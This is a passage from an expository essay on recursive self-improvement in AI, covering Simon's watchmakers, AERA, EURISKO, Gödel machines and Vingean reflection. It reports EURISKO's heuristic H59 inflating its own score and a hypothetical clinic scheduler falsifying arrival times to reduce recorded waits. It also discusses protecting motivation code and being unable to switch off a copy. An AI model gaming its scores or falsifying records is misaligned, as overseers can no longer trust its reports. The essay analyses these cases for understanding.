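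The same commenter argued that people find their brains mysterious because evolution made them messy and because living tissue is hard to probe. Rabbits' brains baffle us in many of the same ways, so the difficulty can't just be that we are studying ourselves. The fact store example is a strong case that an agent can make a single improvement with very little self-understanding, but it depends on accurate documentation. If a module relies on the order in which the store returns facts, and this isn't in any label, doubling the store might break that module. The commenter conceded that the agent could miss a subtle enough disaster.

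Someone else quoted the novelist Greg Egan, who imagined minds that grow from digital seeds, each containing fifteen million interacting "shapers". Egan wrote that the only reliable way to predict the effects of an untried change was usually "to perform every computation that the altered seed itself would have performed". That would mean growing the new mind, so it predicts nothing in advance. The passage is fiction, so it describes a possible system but isn't evidence about real ones. Changing a shaper affects the whole seed, whereas enlarging the fact store affects only a few modules, if the labels are right.

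### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect complex systems to consist of fairly independent parts. In his parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, which falls to pieces. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable unit, ten of these units into a larger one, and ten of the larger units into a watch. When his phone rings, he loses only the unit he is assembling.

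Suppose there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Simon compared their work in three steps:

- Hora finishes a ten-part unit without interruption about nine times in ten, since 0.99^10 is about 0.9. Tempus finishes a watch only 44 times in a million, since 0.99^1000 is about 0.000044. Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each success.
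- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five, so Tempus loses 20 times as much.
- Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus has to complete only one.

Multiplying 20,000 by 20 and dividing by 111 gives about 3,600, and Simon concluded that Tempus takes roughly 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

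The correct figure on these assumptions is closer to 2,000. The calculation charges Hora five parts' worth of work for every attempt, but nine attempts in ten succeed, and each of those takes ten parts. If p is the chance of an interruption, the average number of parts a watchmaker must pick up to finish a unit of n parts is

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

On average, Hora has to place about 10.6 parts to finish one unit and 1,174 to finish a watch, while Tempus has to place about 2.3 million to finish his. At ten seconds a part, Hora makes a watch in a little over three hours, and Tempus would need almost nine months, working day and night.

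Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, so most complex systems in nature should be built from units within units. A self-improving program can copy Hora's method by saving a working version after every small change, so that if a change fails, the program loses only that change. But the parable is about assembling a watch from an existing design. It doesn't show that Hora could redesign one unit without knowing about the others.

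Another of his examples is closer to a search for improvements. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. If the only signal is the safe opening when all ten dials are right, a thief who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty, and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 altogether. The thief doesn't have to understand the lock. The method works because each dial gives a separate signal and its correct setting doesn't depend on the other dials.

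### Near-decomposable systems

A system is near-decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly and the parts interact weakly with one another. Simon illustrates this with a building whose outer walls are perfectly insulated. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, but thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are nearly equal in temperature, though the rooms may still differ greatly. After several days the whole building has almost the same temperature.

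He concluded that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on the others' aggregate behavior. Once the temperatures have evened out within each room, one thermometer per room, rather than one per cubicle, is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change.

This answers part of Yampolskiy's worry that self-analysis gets much harder as a system grows. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, which make 499,500 pairs. If the parts form 100 groups of ten, and the groups affect one another only through a few totals, such as the amount of memory each uses, an improver has to check only 4,500 pairs of parts within the groups and 4,950 pairs of groups. That is 9,450 interactions, less than 2 per cent of the original number. The improver can study one group in detail and use only the totals for the other 99.

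Weak interactions between parts still matter eventually. A heater in one room will hardly warm the neighbouring rooms in an hour, but it will warm the whole building within days. Similarly, a change to one part of a program can look harmless in a short test but affect every other part within a month, as when a routine leaks a little memory each time it runs.

Simon noted that near-decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among imaginable systems but common in nature. He thought evolution may favour them, as the watchmakers suggest, or we may notice mainly the systems we can understand. He considered the first explanation at least half the truth. The second is a problem for arguments from familiar examples, because cars, gases and well-documented software are all systems that people have managed to understand. Software can also be modular because programmers divided it up on purpose, which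 nobody did for the inside of a trained neural network.

### How much self-understanding a seed AI needs

A "seed AI" is a program designed to start small and improve itself by rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky developed the idea in his early essays. A seed AI is usually described as needing to understand the purpose, syntax and architecture of its own programming, and to keep its original goals while it rewrites itself. That understanding is more than the modular agent needed to change one setting. It is roughly what a good programmer knows about a large program after maintaining it for years. Such a programmer knows what each module is for and where to find it but can't predict what the program will do at every step, so even this level of understanding doesn't require self-simulation.

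Yudkowsky's own example requires even less understanding. Suppose an AI stores and retrieves its memories using some algorithm X, and someone asks it to write a better one. This is an ordinary programming problem, but because the AI itself uses X, it can install the new algorithm and remember things better. To write and install it, the AI must know what a memory algorithm has to do, how X works, and which parts of its code use X. It doesn't need to know how it recognises faces or plays chess, unless those abilities rely on some quirk of X. The improvement is recursive if better memory also helps the AI write the next algorithm.

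He contrasted this with humans' position. People know what they see but not how the visual cortex lets them see it, and he thought they badly underestimate the algorithms involved because introspection doesn't reveal them. A person can examine and improve what they know, including their methods of study, but cannot rewrite the machinery that does the learning, whereas a seed AI would have access to both.

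He didn't think such access was enough by itself. In his view, a newly built AI that had to improve itself would get stuck almost at once, so human programmers would have to develop it until it was a competent designer. Similarly, a beginning programmer with perfect documentation still writes bad code. He also claimed that beyond some point each improvement would make enough others possible to set off an intelligence explosion. The memory example does not establish that improvements would compound in this way.

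### Finding and changing one part

To improve its memory algorithm, an AI first has to find out that memory is the problem. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a cycle in which a system diagnoses a limitation, proposes a revision, evaluates it and incorporates it only if the evaluation goes well. Programmers have long used a similar routine to speed up software.

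Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to search 10,000 customer records for duplicates and correctly reports 820 matching pairs. It can improve itself, or a programmer can improve it, as follows.

1. Measure the whole. A timer shows that the run takes 100 seconds.
2. Locate the cost. A tool called a sampling profiler pauses the program 100 times a second and notes which routine is running. Of its 10,000 notes, 6,000 name the routine that compares records, so that routine takes about 60 seconds. If the samples are as good as random ones, this estimate is probably right to within a second.
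3. Explain it. The text of the routine shows that it compares each record with every other one, which takes 99,990,000 comparisons. It compares Smith with Jones and later compares Jones with Smith, although the answer is the same both times.
4. Write a change. The new version compares each pair only once, which halves the number of comparisons to 49,995,000.
5. Test it. The routine now takes 30 seconds and the whole run takes 70, but the program reports 410 matching pairs instead of 820.
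6. Keep the change or revert it. The answer is wrong, so the old version goes back.

The failed test shows a connection between two parts. The old routine found every match twice, and a line elsewhere in the program divided the routine's total by two. After the change, that line halves a total that is already correct. Anyone who searches the program for uses of the routine's result will find the line. With the line removed and the change made again, the program takes 70 seconds and reports 820 matches.

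Improving this routine doesn't require knowing what the program does during its other 40 seconds, though those seconds limit how much faster further work on it can make the program. It does require a correct explanation of the routine and a test that can detect a wrong answer. The profiler provides neither, because it records where the time goes but not why, and it records nothing about the customers' names or the purpose of the search.

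The same steps can make a system better at improving itself. If the system tests each change it considers with the run that used to take 100 seconds, it can now test 51 changes an hour instead of 36. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* also describes a more ambitious version, in which the system proposes a new procedure for making improvements and compares procedures by running trial cycles with each. The trials use the same external standards and the same total budget. Without a fixed budget, a procedure could seem better because it used more computing time.

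### Automata that inspect themselves

A profiler examines a program from outside, but some designers have built self-observation into the system itself. In 1977 Richard Laing published designs for automata that reproduce without a stored blueprint. Laing's machines get the information they need by inspecting their own structure piece by piece, instead of reading a description supplied to them, as von Neumann's machine does.

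A machine can inspect itself if it keeps still whatever it is reading. Otherwise the old problem seems to return, because the machine's reading head changes position as it reads, and the machine would have to keep track of that change too. For example, a machine could consist of two chains of parts, each able to read the other. The first chain reads the second while the second is switched off. They then return to their starting positions and swap roles, so together they read the whole machine without either chain reading itself.

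This takes very little memory. If there are a dozen kinds of part, four bits can record which kind a part is. A machine with 1,000 parts in its two chains could write its description on a tape of 4,000 bits while holding only four bits in memory at a time. It could also skip the tape and add a matching part to its offspring after reading each of its own.

Calude and colleagues held that a finite system cannot, in general, obtain its own description by inspection. Self-inspecting automata are consistent with this because their designer made them easy to inspect. Their parts come in a few known kinds, and the machine can recognise each kind and hold it still. A brain isn't built this way. A machine can therefore obtain a complete description of itself by inspecting itself in parts, but only if it is suitably designed.

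Even for such a machine, copying a stored blueprint may be better than self-inspection. Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* summarises several arguments that this "genetic" reproduction is superior. It also argues that the programs in Tierra, a simulated world where short programs copy themselves and compete for computer time, reproduce genetically, although others had claimed that they inspect themselves. A machine that reproduces by inspecting itself will pass on damage, such as a bent lever, that a machine following a blueprint would not. But it will also pass on useful changes it has acquired during its life, even if nobody has updated the blueprint.

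A self-inspecting automaton observes the kind and position of each of its parts and writes a description or a copy of itself. It never observes its whole state at one moment, because it reads some parts later than others. It also never determines what any part is for.

### A language whose programs can examine their own interpreter

Laing's machines must be inactive while they are read, but Brian Cantwell Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, wanted a program to be able to examine and change itself in the middle of a computation. 3-Lisp, his version of the programming language Lisp, lets a program access the current state of its interpreter, which is the program that runs it.

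Smith thought that a system needs three things to reason about itself: an account of itself, a suitable connection between the account and the system, and a good vantage point. He compared a system without the connection to a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without noticing that the lecture applies to him. He also described a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs an account of what he was doing when he capsized, since a general description of himself would be useless. His conclusions must also affect how he paddles when he gets back in. And he has to think on the shore, close enough to remember the details but no longer in the middle of the event.

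The system's behavior must therefore determine its account of itself, and changing the account must change the behavior. An ordinary self-description meets neither condition. Editing a printout of a program's source code, for example, does not change how the program runs.

In 3-Lisp the account has two main parts. The environment records what each name currently stands for, for example that x is 1. The continuation represents everything the program still has to do with the result of the current step. A program can call a reflective procedure, which runs at the level of the interpreter. It receives the environment, the continuation and the expressions it was called with, and it determines what happens next.

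Smith gives an example that amounts to calculating 2 + 3 × (4 ÷ (x − 1)) when x is 1, which would mean dividing by zero. Before the program starts the multiplication, a reflective procedure saves the current continuation, which is "add the result to 2 and finish". When x turns out to be 1, the program calls another reflective procedure with the number 15. The continuation is now "divide 4 by the result, multiply by 3, add 2 and finish". The procedure discards this and passes 15 to the saved continuation. The program adds 2 and returns 17 without doing the division. Most languages that allow such jumps have them built in, but in 3-Lisp a user can define them in a few lines.

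A reflective procedure is itself a program, so it needs an interpreter, which needs another interpreter, and so on. Smith describes 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of interpreters. A finite computer can run it because all but a finite number of the interpreters do the same standard job, so the computer has to keep a separate state only for levels where something unusual is happening.

A program at any level of the tower can observe the environment and continuation of the level below and write replacements for them. It doesn't observe its own environment and continuation while it runs. Those belong to the level above, where a program would also have a state that it doesn't observe. The programs never observe anything that the theory of environments and continuations leaves out, such as how long each step takes or where the computer stores its data. (A 3-Lisp program would need a separate timer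 to measure that one of its routines takes 60 seconds.) Smith also points out, in discussing the simpler interpreters on which he based 3-Lisp, that whatever carries out the steps never appears in the account.

3-Lisp gives a program much better access to itself than most languages do, and the program can change its behaviour greatly with access to only one level at a time. But the language doesn't determine which changes would be improvements. In the example above, a human programmer had already decided that 15 was a sensible answer when x was 1.

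### A system made of many small models

AERA was an attempt to build a system that makes such decisions for itself. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, designed it to control machines such as robots and power grids in surroundings that nobody can fully describe in advance. It starts from a small amount of code written by its designers and learns the rest from experience, as models that can number in the thousands. Each model is tiny, a property the researchers call "peewee granularity". They argue that replacing a small model disturbs the rest of the system less than replacing a large one. In effect, they tried to make AERA near-decomposable by design.

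Each model links two patterns. When the system observes something that fits the first pattern, it uses the model to predict the second. When it has a goal that fits the second pattern, it uses the model to derive the first as a possible subgoal. For example, a model might link boarding a bus of a certain colour, route number and licence plate with arriving at Reykjavik University. The system can use this model to predict where a bus will go or to suggest which bus to take.

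A fixed core program, the executive, runs the models. Each time a model makes a prediction, the executive puts a record of this into memory, where the system treats it in the same way as information from a camera or microphone. AERA can therefore learn models of its own models, such as one that predicts when another will fail. A monitoring program checks each prediction against what happens and updates the model's reliability, which is

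reliability = correct predictions / (total predictions + 1)

The extra 1 lowers the score most for models with few attempts. A model that was right in its only attempt scores 0.5, one that was right in 9 of 10 attempts scores 0.82, and one that was right in 90 of 100 scores 0.89.

If a model's reliability falls below a certain threshold, AERA phases it out. The model still makes predictions, and the system still checks them, but no other model uses them. AERA restores the model if its reliability recovers and deletes it if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold. Nivel and colleagues noticed that a model with a long record is slow to change status. A model that has been right 900 times in 1,000 would have to fail 800 times in a row before its score fell to 0.5. They therefore base the decision on a score calculated as if the model had made a smaller, fixed number of predictions.

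AERA looks for new models when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal unexpectedly. It searches its recent records for an earlier event that might explain the outcome. It also adds conditions to the models it already has. Suppose two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates both go to the university. AERA adds the condition that yellow number 19 buses go there, whatever their plates. If a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 then go elsewhere, it adds another condition that yellow buses don't go there, except for the number 19. It does all this by comparing records of one model's successes and failures, without examining its thousands of other models.

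The small models depend on one another, because one model's prediction often triggers the next model. AERA estimates how likely the final prediction is by multiplying the reliabilities of all the models in the chain. A chain of five models, each with a reliability of 0.9, gives a final prediction with a likelihood of only 0.59. If one model becomes less reliable, so does every chain that includes it, and the system may have to check many predictions to find which model is responsible.

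AERA observes a good deal of its own activity, including which models ran, whether they were right and how far behind schedule it is. It writes new models and conditions, and some models can adjust settings in the executive. But it cannot rewrite the executive's own algorithms, including those that search for new models. Nivel and colleagues also prevent it from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, because otherwise it might escape the limits its designers set. They therefore call its self-improvement "bounded", and they don't consider the lack of complete self-modification a defect.

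They report that a prototype learned to take part in real-time spoken and visual dialogue with people by watching others do it. They also argue that better models lead to better plans, which direct the system's attention to more useful information, from which it learns better models. Learning to hold a conversation is some evidence that a system can acquire a complex skill by revising small parts of itself. It is weaker evidence for the loop they describe, since a system can get much better at a task without getting better at learning.

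AERA can also be wrong about its own parts. It never has time to process all its input, so it concentrates on what seems most relevant to its goals and discards much of the rest. If it has found no evidence either way by a prediction's deadline, it counts the prediction as a failure. Sometimes the evidence did arrive, but AERA had discarded it. AERA allows for this by treating its record that the event didn't happen as less than certain, but it still lowers the reliability rating of the model that made the correct prediction.

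## The view that testing can replace self-knowledge

AERA drops a model whose predictions keep failing, whatever the reason. Some people think a system could make all its improvements in roughly this way, by trying changes and keeping the ones that work better. They think people on all sides of the dispute overrate self-knowledge, because a system that can test a change doesn't need to understand the part it is changing.

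### Improvement without understanding

Evolution improved brains for hundreds of millions of years without a model of any brain. Mutations changed the genes that guide brain growth, and the new versions spread when their carriers left more offspring.

Machine learning is a more recent example. Researchers regularly improve neural networks they cannot explain. They change the training data or the number of layers, retrain the network and compare the scores. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) point to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players after several hours of training.

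But training differs from blind trial and error because, at each step, the computer calculates for every parameter whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the network's errors. It then adjusts all the parameters accordingly. Without this calculation, it would have to test the parameters one at a time, and a large network has billions of them. So training uses detailed information about the network, even though nobody involved can say what a given parameter is for.

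The success of machine learning changed some people's minds about seed AI. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, by Soares and Bensinger, says that no approach to AI worked very well in 2003, and it was reasonable to guess that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who understood it could then write a seed AI. Instead, researchers found fairly brute-force methods that produce a lot of intelligence with little understanding. Soares and Bensinger conclude that people might "fumble their way" to an artificial general intelligence that can do drastic things before it does much self-improvement. If its mind is complicated and messy enough, it might work out how to build lethal nanotechnology before it understands how its own mind works.

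This is a good argument that great ability doesn't require self-understanding. Chess programs already beat every human player without any account of how they do it. But the argument is less informative about self-improvement, because in this story people do the improving. Soares and Bensinger also think it plausible that the first general reasoners could get a big boost from working on their own architecture, so they don't dismiss self-understanding.

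### Testing a copy

The friend's regress arises when a system has to keep a complete record of itself inside itself. A system that tests a copy doesn't have to. Suppose the gigabyte machine writes a changed version of its ten-kilobyte program and sends it to a second machine, which runs it on a million test records. The second machine passes through a vast number of states, each eight billion bits long, but the first machine records none of them. It needs only the new version's text, which is 80,000 bits long, and a score, which fits in 64 bits. The first machine installs the new version if it finishes within a set time and beats the present version's score. It therefore doesn't need the general test for improvement that Rice's theorem rules out.

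Using a copy also protects the original. Turchin and Denkenberger note that a system may crash if it rewrites its own core, the code that runs constantly and produces most of its intelligent behaviour, so it needs to make such changes in a new copy. The system then risks being unable to switch the copy off.

They nevertheless list self-modelling among the necessary conditions for self-improving AI, arguing that an agent with no idea of its own existence cannot start to think about improving itself. The self-model they have in mind is much smaller than the system and does not include a model of itself. An agent that has to plan its own improvement probably does need something like this. But if a programmer has already set up the loop of making, testing and installing changes, the system needs to know little more than which file to edit.

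### How much a little observation saves

The following numbers are invented, but they illustrate what partial self-observation can add to testing. Suppose a system has 1,000 components, that changing any one of 5 of them would improve it, and that its test always recognises an improvement. If it picks a component at random each time, and may pick the same one twice, each trial has a 1 in 200 chance of success. On average,

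number of trials = components to choose from / components worth changing

which gives 200. Now suppose that some observation, such as a profile of where the running time goes, narrows the field to 20 components that include all 5. The average falls to 4. (If the system never repeats a trial, the averages are about 167 and 3.5.)

The observation is worth making if it takes less work than the 196 trials it saves, even if it explains nothing. It may be wrong, and if the 20 components include none of the right ones, testing them will never succeed. But if the list were correct, 20 failures in a row would happen only about three times in a thousand, so after that many failures the system could go back to the full 1,000, having wasted only 20 trials.

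Narrowing the search saves many more tests when components have to change together. If changing exactly one pair out of 1,000 components would improve the system, a blind search has 499,500 pairs to choose from. Narrowing the search to 20 components that include both leaves 190 pairs.

Observation also makes the test results more trustworthy. Suppose the test passes every real improvement but also passes, by luck, 1% of useless or harmful changes. A system that tries all 1,000 components once will keep 5 real improvements and about 10 bad changes. If it tries only the 20 that observation picked out, it will keep the same 5 improvements and, about six times out of seven, no bad changes.

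### What tests cost and what they miss

Turchin and Denkenberger call testing the most time-consuming part of self-improvement. A chess programmer told them that confirming a 1 per cent improvement takes more than 10,000 games between the old version and the new one, or about a day on a home computer. Their example is a result of 5,050 wins to 4,950. That result is weak evidence, because if there were no draws, a new version that was only as good as the old one would do at least that well about one time in six. If the new version kept winning at the same rate for 40,000 games, that chance would fall to about 2 per cent.

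Trials cost far more when they involve training a large AI model. At $10 million each, the 200 blind trials in the illustration would cost $2 billion, and the 4 informed ones $40 million. Researchers can spend less by trying changes on small models first, but a change that helps a small model doesn't always help a large one.

Tests also miss whatever they don't measure, and they can easily miss rare failures of the kind they do measure. If a new version fails once in 10,000 runs, then 10,000 test runs will miss the fault more than a third of the time, and it takes about 30,000 runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 per cent. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the problem to get exponentially worse as systems become more complex, because the number of possible internal states grows exponentially with the number of variables. That would follow if a tester had to try every state, but a tester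 who only wants to know how often a system fails in ordinary use needs the same 30,000 runs for a large system as for a small one. The test result may not hold, though, once people start to use the system differently.

They also argue that once an AI surpasses people, nobody will have a stock of solved problems of known difficulty to test it on. The AI could still compete against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did, but this works best where the winner is clear.

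### EURISKO

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes one of the earliest programs to improve its own methods by trying them out. The program, also called EURISKO, shows both how far testing can go and how much help it may need. It looked for new concepts in several fields, and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide its search.

EURISKO grew out of an earlier program, AM, which explored mathematics with heuristics that never changed. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM started from set theory and rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. But after its first 200 discoveries, the proportion of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10, and it began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat decided that heuristics written for sets were a poor guide to arithmetic, so he designed EURISKO to revise its heuristics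 as well.

EURISKO stored each concept and each heuristic as a record with labelled slots, one of which held its "Worth", a score from 0 to 1,000. In a war game called Traveller, energy guns started with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. A separate score measured how useful a record had been to the program's own research, and energy guns lost 100 points on that score when attempts to find analogies with other weapons failed.

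EURISKO stored its heuristics as records like any others, so it could apply one heuristic to another. One rule advised generalising any heuristic that had often succeeded, and EURISKO used it to generalise a heuristic called H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in the condition for considering it. EURISKO considered the new version much more often than the original but found it relevant no more often. It deleted the new version and wrote several rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. After testing them, it kept a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, along with a variant of another. This is a small example of a system getting better at improving itself.

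EURISKO's best-known success came at the 1981 national Traveller tournament, where each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. According to Johnson, it had prepared by fighting about 10,000 simulated battles. Most players brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. After four exchanges of fire in a typical battle, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. EURISKO won the tournament and won again in 1982 under different rules.

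Nobody connected with the program had ever played the game, and Lenat thought EURISKO's lack of common sense helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looks like. It mostly found loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The simulation followed the tournament's own rules, so whatever won in the test would also win in the tournament, even though a real navy could learn nothing from this trick.

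EURISKO relied on Lenat's judgment as well as on testing. After every 12 hours or so of computing, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. The project took 1,300 hours of computer time, which implies about a hundred such reviews. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the victory and the program 40, and said neither could have won alone. A good part of the selection therefore depended on someone who could read a heuristic and see what was wrong with it.

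Undirected changes to the program's code also worked badly. Lenat compared a large program to thousands of pieces in an unstable equilibrium, where almost any random change causes an error. He had hoped that EURISKO would usefully modify the code that controlled it, but its attempts always produced bugs. Changes to the heuristics went better after he divided their code among many more slots, each with a known purpose, which in effect made the heuristics more nearly decomposable. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same simple ways of altering and combining pieces began to produce a high proportion of useful heuristics.

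He found something similar when he used EURISKO to simulate the evolution of animals. Random mutation made almost no progress, but mutation guided by heuristics progressed rapidly. One kind of heuristic recorded which changes had occurred together in successful animals, so that a single offspring might have thicker fur, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. The program had to learn which traits to change together, and in the illustration above, a blind search needs the most trials when changes must be made together.

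The scores could also mislead. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. Whenever the program produced a highly valued conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because EURISKO rewarded rules for having their names on good discoveries, H59 could score well without making any.

More testing under the same scoring system would only have kept giving H59 high scores. Lenat found the problem by watching what the rule did, which is a form of partial observation. He then had trouble preventing a recurrence, because the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually made a small part of the code that they could not change, much as AERA's designers later did with the part that manages its motivations. Lenat therefore had to give up complete self-modification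 before he could trust EURISKO's scores.

### The bootstrap fallacy

AM and EURISKO are the usual examples of what some AI researchers call the bootstrap fallacy. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) defines this as the mistaken belief that a machine could improve itself without limit. Researchers had spent decades building systems that were supposed to do so, and every one had "run out of steam" at a disappointingly low level. Hall finds it ironic that people cite AM and EURISKO, since these two came closest to the kind of learning everyone wanted.

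He explains the stalling as a problem of search. When a program finds something useful, it adds it to its stock, which enlarges the space it has to search next. AM's early definitions were a couple of lines long and its later ones half a page. Its methods for altering short definitions rarely produced anything useful from long ones. If each symbol has 20 possible replacements, there are 18,000 ways to change two symbols at once in a 10-symbol definition and 1,980,000 in a 100-symbol one.

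Hall also considers an argument about bias, the built-in assumptions that any learning system needs about what it is likely to find. Stronger assumptions make a system learn faster but restrict what it can learn, so any system fast enough to be useful might be too narrow to keep improving forever.

His first reply is that evolution faces the same search problem. It also produces structures that enlarge the space of possible changes, so by this reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, it must have some way of keeping the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and programmers might be able to copy that method.

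The reply that he finds most convincing concerns science. An individual scientist can get stuck with the wrong assumptions, but a community contains people with many different ones and can eventually find some that fit. He sees no upper limit to what science can learn, and concludes that a machine able to imitate the whole scientific community could improve without limit. Because this would require many AIs at the level of research scientists, he expected any takeoff to be slower than others feared. (He also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, which now looks like a poor guess.)

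Both replies are good evidence against a fixed ceiling, but they don't support testing without knowledge equally well. Evolution works without any understanding, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms to get from single cells to people. Science has been much faster, and scientists use what they already understand to choose which few of the possible experiments to run.

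## The view that partial knowledge improves ability but cannot protect goals

The tests in the previous section all measured ability, such as games won or seconds taken. Some researchers accept that testing and partial knowledge can improve a system's ability, but doubt that either can show a successor still has its predecessor's goals. A goal here means any outcome the system's choices tend to bring about.

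A programmer can find out whether a new sorting routine is faster just by timing it. But whether a system's successor still pursues the same goal depends on every choice it will make, including choices in situations nobody has met yet, and any part of the successor that affects those choices can matter.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI scheduler to shorten patients' waiting times. The scheduler rewrites its own planning routine, and in a test on the records of 1,000 past days the new version cuts the average wait from 40 minutes to 25. Once installed, the new version finds that it can also change the arrival times in the clinic's computer. The recorded wait falls to five minutes, but patients wait as long as ever. The test couldn't have revealed this, because the old records were fixed and the scheduler could only move appointments. The goal may not even have changed, since the scheduler may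 have been reducing the recorded wait all along, with a planner too weak for anyone to notice that this differed from reducing the real one.

The contrast between ability and goals isn't perfect. Ability can also fail where nobody looked, as with the assistant that got worse at Welsh. And some changes can hardly affect goals. If a programmer proves that a new routine gives the same output as the old one for every input, then every choice that depends only on those outputs stays the same. Changes meant to alter what the system chooses, such as a better planner, are harder, and some researchers have turned to mathematical proof to deal with them.

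### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Gödel Machines* presents the design, which takes its name from Gödel's self-referential formulas. The starting software has a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites. It also includes a list of axioms from which the searcher derives theorems. As Zhang and colleagues restate the design, the axioms cover:

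- how the hardware moves from one state to the next
- the rewards the machine receives and the costs it pays
- whatever the designers know about the environment
- the rules for reasoning about uncertainty and about strings of symbols
- the machine's initial state, which includes its software
- its utility, defined as the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life.

The axioms are part of the software they describe, but *2006* (2007), an overview of the history and prospects of AI, points out that this isn't circular, any more than a quine is.

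The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, giving each a limited amount of time. It is looking for a rewrite together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem, which compares two futures from some moment t₁:

expected utility if the rewrite runs at t₁ > expected utility if it does not

If the proof is valid and t₁ has not passed, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite can change anything in memory except the clock and the incoming data, so it can replace the problem solver, the axioms or the proof searcher.

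In the second future, the machine keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now beats waiting. Suppose the machine earns 10 units of reward an hour and has 100 hours left. It has found a rewrite that would raise this rate to 12, and with another hour of searching it would find one that raises the rate to 13. If the first rewrite deletes the proof searcher, switching now earns 1,200 units, while waiting earns 10 + 99 × 13 = 1,297. The target theorem is then false, so the machine can't prove it unless its axioms are faulty. If the first rewrite keeps the searcher running at the same speed, switching now earns 12 + 99 × 13 = 1,299, and the theorem is true. Deleting the searcher would be worthwhile only if there were nothing much better left to find, and *2006* confirms that the design allows the machine to delete it in that case.

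This comparison is why *Gödel Machines* describes every rewrite as globally optimal, though only relative to what the axioms can prove. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, "then humans will not find one either". That is right if the humans must also prove the rewrite useful from the same axioms. But engineers often make changes they can't prove useful, and many of those changes work.

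A Gödel machine needs a complete description of itself, but it doesn't need to simulate itself, because one proof can cover infinitely many runs. It can use the description one piece at a time. It might first prove that a new routine gives the same outputs in fewer steps, and then that no other part of the program depends on how the routine works internally. Only the last theorem, that the time saved never reduces the reward, is about the machine's whole future.

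The design protects goals in one respect, because the machine evaluates each rewrite by its current utility function. It would reject a successor with different goals unless it could prove that building the successor serves its present ones. But this protection depends on the axioms used in the proof. Zhang and colleagues state the optimality theorem for consistent axioms, which never lead to a contradiction. Consistency isn't strictly enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. Also, if the axioms of the clinic's scheduler equate its reward with the recorded waiting time, it could prove that falsifying the records is optimal. Zhang and colleagues report that people who build practical self-improving systems have given up this standard of proof and use statistical tests.

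### Reasoning about a smarter successor

A system that improves its planner will have a successor that finds plans the original would not have thought of. *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions, even if those versions are far more intelligent. Fallenstein and Soares call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot foresee in detail what a much more intelligent mind would do.

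The argument behind the name is easiest to see with chess. Suppose a program could predict its successor's move in every position before its own clock ran out. It could then play those moves itself, and would already be as good as the successor. So if the successor is better, the program can't predict all of its moves. The program may still have good reason to think that the successor will win, but it has to reach that conclusion by reasoning abstractly, from facts such as "the successor makes a move only after finding that the move improves its position".

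This limits what an agent can foresee, but the agent can often still check a result once it has one. A program that can't find the two prime factors of a 300-digit number can instantly verify them by multiplying them if its successor supplies them. Checking is much harder when the successor proposes a plan whose effects will take ten years to appear, because no short calculation will confirm those effects.

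### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent that relies on proof can approve a successor on such abstract grounds. They say agents "tile" if each is willing to build another that works on the same principles, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

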